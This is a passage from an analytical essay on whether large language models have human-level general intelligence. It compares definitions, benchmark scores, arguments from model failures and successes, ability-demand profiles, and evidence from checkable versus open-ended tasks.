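An LLM is far too small to store a reply to every message, so it must be working out many of its answers somehow. This matters for how to tell whether something is intelligent, but not for what intelligence is. *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, another hostile reply to the *Nature* article, published in Catholic World Report, separates these two questions. Chen and colleagues mainly need behaviour to be good evidence of intelligence.

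Maudlin has a further argument about evidence. A glance is usually enough to tell that something in a grocery shop is fruit, but not if one knows that people have spent years making convincing imitations. Bayes' rule makes this precise. If I means that a system is intelligent and B is its behaviour, then

$$\frac{P(I \mid B)}{P(\text{not } I \mid B)} = \frac{P(I)}{P(\text{not } I)} \times \frac{P(B \mid I)}{P(B \mid \text{not } I)}$$

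The first ratio on the right is enormous for a person, even before they speak, and lower for a machine. The second ratio is also lower for a machine trained on human writing, because that training makes intelligent-sounding replies likely whether or not the machine is intelligent. The same conversation can therefore be convincing evidence that a stranger is intelligent and weak evidence that a chatbot is, without any bias. But the second ratio rises for behaviour that a machine could not have copied. For example, nobody has written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so imitation alone would be a poor explanation for a machine's proof of it.

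Similar behaviour can still have different causes. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite pigeons that learned to pick out photographs containing people, including new ones. This does not show that pigeons reason abstractly. They also describe a comparison in which LLMs often rated news sources as people did but used different criteria, and gave confident ratings where people held back for lack of evidence. A different process matters when it gives different answers in new cases, as an unintended rule for a grid puzzle may do, but it isn't a defect in itself.

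Under some definitions of intelligence, no such comparison can settle the question. Salvaggio's *The Illusion of AGI or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*, published in Tech Policy Press, describes intelligence as an inner state that makes discernment possible, including an impulse to raise and resolve doubts. On that view, behaviour is at best indirect evidence of intelligence.

### Definitions and their verdicts

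The oldest definitions included physical tasks, so an LLM without a robot fails them. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* quotes Marvin Minsky's 1970 prediction that machines would soon read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics. It also mentions the "coffee test", in which a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make coffee.

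Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical definition in 2007. They measured an agent's intelligence by how well it achieves goals across all computable environments, giving simpler environments more weight:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^{\pi}$$

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, V is the agent's expected reward there, and K is the environment's algorithmic complexity. Nobody can calculate K in general, so nobody can calculate the score. The score also has no threshold for human-level intelligence. Quattrociocchi and colleagues appeal to the definition because it requires success in a broad range of environments, but it can't be used to decide whether LLMs are human-level.

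The definition of Hendrycks and colleagues does give one, because only a score of 100% counts as AGI. These are the scores they published in 2025, out of ten for each component:

| Component | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Missing from GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 | 3 |
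| Working memory | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 27 | 57 | 43 |

Only three of the 43 missing points concern reasoning about new problems. Two are for induction, and one is for adaptation, the ability to infer an unstated rule from feedback on one's answers. Most of the rest concern memory, the senses and speed. So on this definition, the failures that attract the most attention are a small part of what separated GPT-5 from a well-educated adult. A point in the profile evidently doesn't guarantee consistent success. GPT-5 earned the one point available for recognising letters and decoding words, though ChatGPT insisted in August 2025 that "blueberry" had three b's.

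The largest gap was in storing new memories. In one sample question, the model has to recall the name of somebody it met yesterday. A model could answer some of these questions using a harness that saves notes, so its score depends partly on whether those notes count as its memory.

Whether a generally intelligent system needs every component is also debatable. David Duffy, commenting at Daily Nous, compares LLMs to people with neurological conditions such as Korsakoff's syndrome, which damages memory, and doubts that such deficits rule out general intelligence. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a person who could form no new long-term memories could score at most 90%. This doesn't refute the definition, which is meant to test whether a machine matches a well-educated adult across the whole range of abilities. GPT-5 could fail that test and still have the kind of general ability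 that people have, which is what Chen and colleagues want to establish.

These are the verdicts side by side:

| Definition | What it requires | Verdict on LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Breadth and depth comparable to an individual person's | Yes, by February 2026 |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | A well-educated adult's ability in all ten components | No for GPT-5 |
| Legg and Hutter | Achieving goals across all computable environments | A matter of degree |
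| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | Robust, flexible and self-directed competence | No, in early 2026 |
| ARC Prize | Learning any skill a human can, just as efficiently | No, in September 2026 |
| Minsky and the coffee test | Physical as well as mental tasks | No, without a robot |

*Turing cycles*, a reply to the *Nature* article, treats human-level intelligence as a loose collection of related abilities, so that models have it in one sense and lack it in another. The table supports this view. The dispute is partly about words, but the two sides also disagree about which abilities the models have.

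### The argument from failure

Columbia Engineering's *What's AGI and Why Are AI Experts Skeptical*, written when GPT-4 was new, doubts that a model can be smarter than humans if it can't tell when the third letter of a word is k. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. General intelligence needs a certain ability.
2. A task requires that ability.
3. The model fails the task.
4. So the model lacks the ability, and therefore general intelligence.

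The conclusion doesn't follow. Driving requires eyesight, but a person who can't drive isn't necessarily blind. What the argument needs is the converse, that anyone with the ability would succeed at the task under the conditions of the test. If A means having the ability and S means succeeding, the valid form is

$$A \Rightarrow S, \quad \text{not } S \quad \therefore \quad \text{not } A$$

In many of the eight cases, a model could have the relevant ability and still fail. One reason is that the input can hide information the task depends on, as tokens hide letters. In a legal example at Leiter Reports, Brian Leiter says that LLMs decide cases more like law students than like judges, because judges partly rely on reasons they leave out of their written decisions. A commenter replies that this would show ignorance rather than a lack of intelligence. Researchers can test whether missing information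 is the cause by supplying it in a form the model can use and seeing whether the model still fails. Claude solved one grid puzzle as text after failing it as screenshots, so its first failure was weak evidence about its capacity for abstraction.

Test conditions may also forbid the intermediate steps a person would use, as they did in some counting tests. Researchers can fix this by allowing those steps or by testing people under the same restriction.

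A model may also fail a task because it is weak in a second ability that the task requires. GPT-4's low scores on letter-string analogies, for example, could have come from trouble finding the rule or trouble locating letters in an unfamiliar alphabet. A control question can separate such explanations, as the question about the number of girls in Alice's family did.

Long tasks are harder because small errors add up even if no single step is hard, as they can in a long list of moves for the Tower of Hanoi. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) call this amalgamation in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. Evaluations can account for it by scoring each step as well as the whole task.

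General intelligence may also not require the ability being tested. Johnson notes that an octopus can control its eight arms independently, and nobody thinks less of people for being unable to do so. Counting 200 identical symbols without aids may be a similar case. Noticing that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed is different because it takes only ordinary knowledge and a moment's thought.

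Li and colleagues' paired everyday questions avoid most of these problems, so the models' score of 73% on questions like the car wash one is good evidence of a weakness. But a model that is right 73% of the time has some of the ability and uses it unreliably, so the score doesn't show that the ability is missing altogether.

The result also applies only to the models tested. Sceptics often infer a limit on all LLMs from one model's failure, and later models have exceeded several of these supposed limits. GPT-4 got about a fifth of the shuffled-alphabet puzzles right without code, and GPT-5.4 got more than 97%. A claim about every possible LLM needs a reason why no larger or better-trained model could succeed, and a test score doesn't provide one.

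### The argument from success

The opposite argument runs:

1. Only a system with a certain ability could succeed at a task.
2. The model succeeds.
3. So the model has the ability.
4. A system with enough such abilities, at a high enough level, has general intelligence.

The first three steps are valid, but a model can often succeed in other ways, such as through contamination, where the test question was in its training data. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved the published problem about Alice's brother almost perfectly but did badly on a similar unpublished one. Using new questions fixes the argument if they differ from the old ones in more than names and numbers.

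Shortcuts are another route. A model that always recommends driving passes the car wash test, and o3 reached many correct grids through rules that Chollet's puzzles were never about. Multiple-choice questions add guessing. If a model knows 60% of the answers and guesses the rest from four options, it scores

$$0.60 + \frac{0.40}{4} = 70\%$$

Paired questions and several test cases for each rule make shortcuts less profitable, and open-ended questions remove most of the benefit of guessing.

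The harness may also contribute to a model's results, as it did when it included instructions for two older Claude models to write each game's rules as a program. Researchers can report results with and without this help, and give human testers similar aids.

Contamination and shortcuts are unusually unlikely explanations for the Riemann proof, because there was no existing proof to copy and Lean would have rejected one with a gap. The remaining difficulty is that Alpöge guided Claude for months. A mathematician who had received that much guidance would share the credit, but nobody would doubt their ability to do mathematics.

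The inference from particular abilities to general intelligence is less certain. In *Jagged Intelligence*, published in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell argues that one kind of skill can often predict similar skills in people, but not in AI. Exams depend on this connection between skills. A bar exam covers little of what a lawyer does, but it is useful because people who pass can usually learn the rest. GPT-5.6 did very well on grid puzzles and very badly on games without instructions. Even allowing for the harness, that gap is larger than one would expect if a person took both tests of abstraction.

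Every ability therefore needs its own evidence. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) similarly argues that rising scores can't establish general intelligence while the available tests leave out some of its requirements. Demanding evidence for every ability can go too far, because nobody tests every ability in a person either. A reasonable compromise is to test a wide sample of abilities and include tasks that the developers did not expect.

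### How much of an ability a test demands

Zhou and colleagues offer a way to measure how well a model can reason, rather than just whether it can. They describe both tasks and models on the same 18 scales. Eleven cover mental capabilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other things that make a task harder, which are how unusual it is and how much of it there is. Each task gets a level on each scale, from 0 (no such demand) upwards. A separate measure records how easy the answer is to guess.

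For example, in a psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket may demand level 4 on understanding other minds, but level 0 on quantitative reasoning.

An LLM assigned the levels for 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, after the researchers had checked that its ratings agreed with people's. They then ran 15 models on the questions and worked out each model's ability from how its success fell as the demands rose. The simplest way to use the result is to predict success only if every ability $a_i$ is at least as high as the matching demand $d_i$:

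$$a_i \ge d_i \quad \text{for every scale } i$$

In their illustration, a model has abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) and a task has demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model should fail because the task demands level 4 on the second scale and the model has only level 2. Averages would hide this, since the model's is 2.25 and the task's is 1.25. Benchmark scores have the same drawback. For example, DeepSeek-R1's average of 79.8% on a set of competition problems doesn't show which problem it will miss.

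According to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026), the study, published in *Nature* on 1 April 2026, explains why researchers reach opposite conclusions about whether AI can reason. Some tests need only basic problem-solving, while others need advanced logic. A model at level 3 would pass a test that demands level 2 and fail one that demands level 4. Researchers using the first test would report that the model reasons, those using the second would report that it doesn't, and both groups would be partly right.

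The profiles also showed that knowledge depended mostly on a model's size. Models trained to write out long chains of thought were better at logic, learning and abstraction and, more surprisingly, at understanding other minds.

This explanation fits much of the disagreement over the eight cases, but not all of it. In 2023, GPT-4 almost always gave the right number of sisters for Alice's brother when Alice had one sister, and almost never when she had four. Any sensible scale would rate the two questions as equally demanding. Demand levels can explain why models do worse on harder tasks, but they are less useful for explaining why a model fails a task that is no harder than one it has solved.

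The people who draw up such profiles also disagree about what to include. Zhou and colleagues consider working memory and processing speed not very informative about AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues give each of them a tenth of the total score, and the two together account for 13 of the 43 points GPT-5 lost.

### Checkable and open-ended tasks

A program can check the answers to almost all the tasks in the eight cases. This makes the tasks convenient for research, but AI also improves fastest on tasks of this kind, because reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable signal of success. Code and mathematics provide that signal, unlike the choice of a research direction.

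Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between the two kinds of work. They had AI agents do open-ended research and write papers about it, which expert reviewers firmly rejected. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

METR found a similar difference. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's original results, the length of task that frontier models could complete doubled every four months, or eightfold in a year. The November 2026 update added tasks that depend on judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

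Results from everyday work support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared projections from benchmarks with figures from inside two companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected task length was 33 times what OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times what Google had found. These projections combine METR's measurements with another index, so the extrapolation may account for some of the difference.

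Formal mathematics is the most checkable kind of task. Kruer (2026), in *why i'm still bearish on LLMs after navier-stokes*, accepts the Navier–Stokes proof but calls such problems the best possible case for AI agents, because the theorem is already an exact specification that mathematicians have examined for decades. In most fields, someone would have to write the specification first, which can take more effort than the work itself. Kruer's example is processor design, where a typical project has about three times as many engineers specifying and checking the design as producing it. On this view, success in mathematics is weak evidence that LLMs can do jobs in which much of the work is deciding what counts as success.

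Todd (2026) replies in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress* that critics confuse AI being worse at something with AI improving slowly at it. Todd argues that tasks vary in how easy they are to check, that skills learned on the easily checked ones carry over to the others, and that AI is only a couple of years behind on the harder-to-check ones. Todd accepts that AI may be improving more slowly than average at research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing. Kapoor and colleagues also expect rapid progress, so they and Todd disagree mostly about whether the gap on harder-to-check tasks will close.

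The gap weakens the case for expert-level AI more than the case for human-level AI. Chen and colleagues' expert level includes practical and creative reasoning, where success is hardest to check. But most well-educated adults couldn't write a publishable research paper or design an evaluation that METR would use, so failing at these tasks doesn't put a model below an ordinary person. A fairer test would use open-ended work that ordinary people do well, such as planning a family event or settling a dispute between colleagues. People would judge the results without knowing who had produced them.
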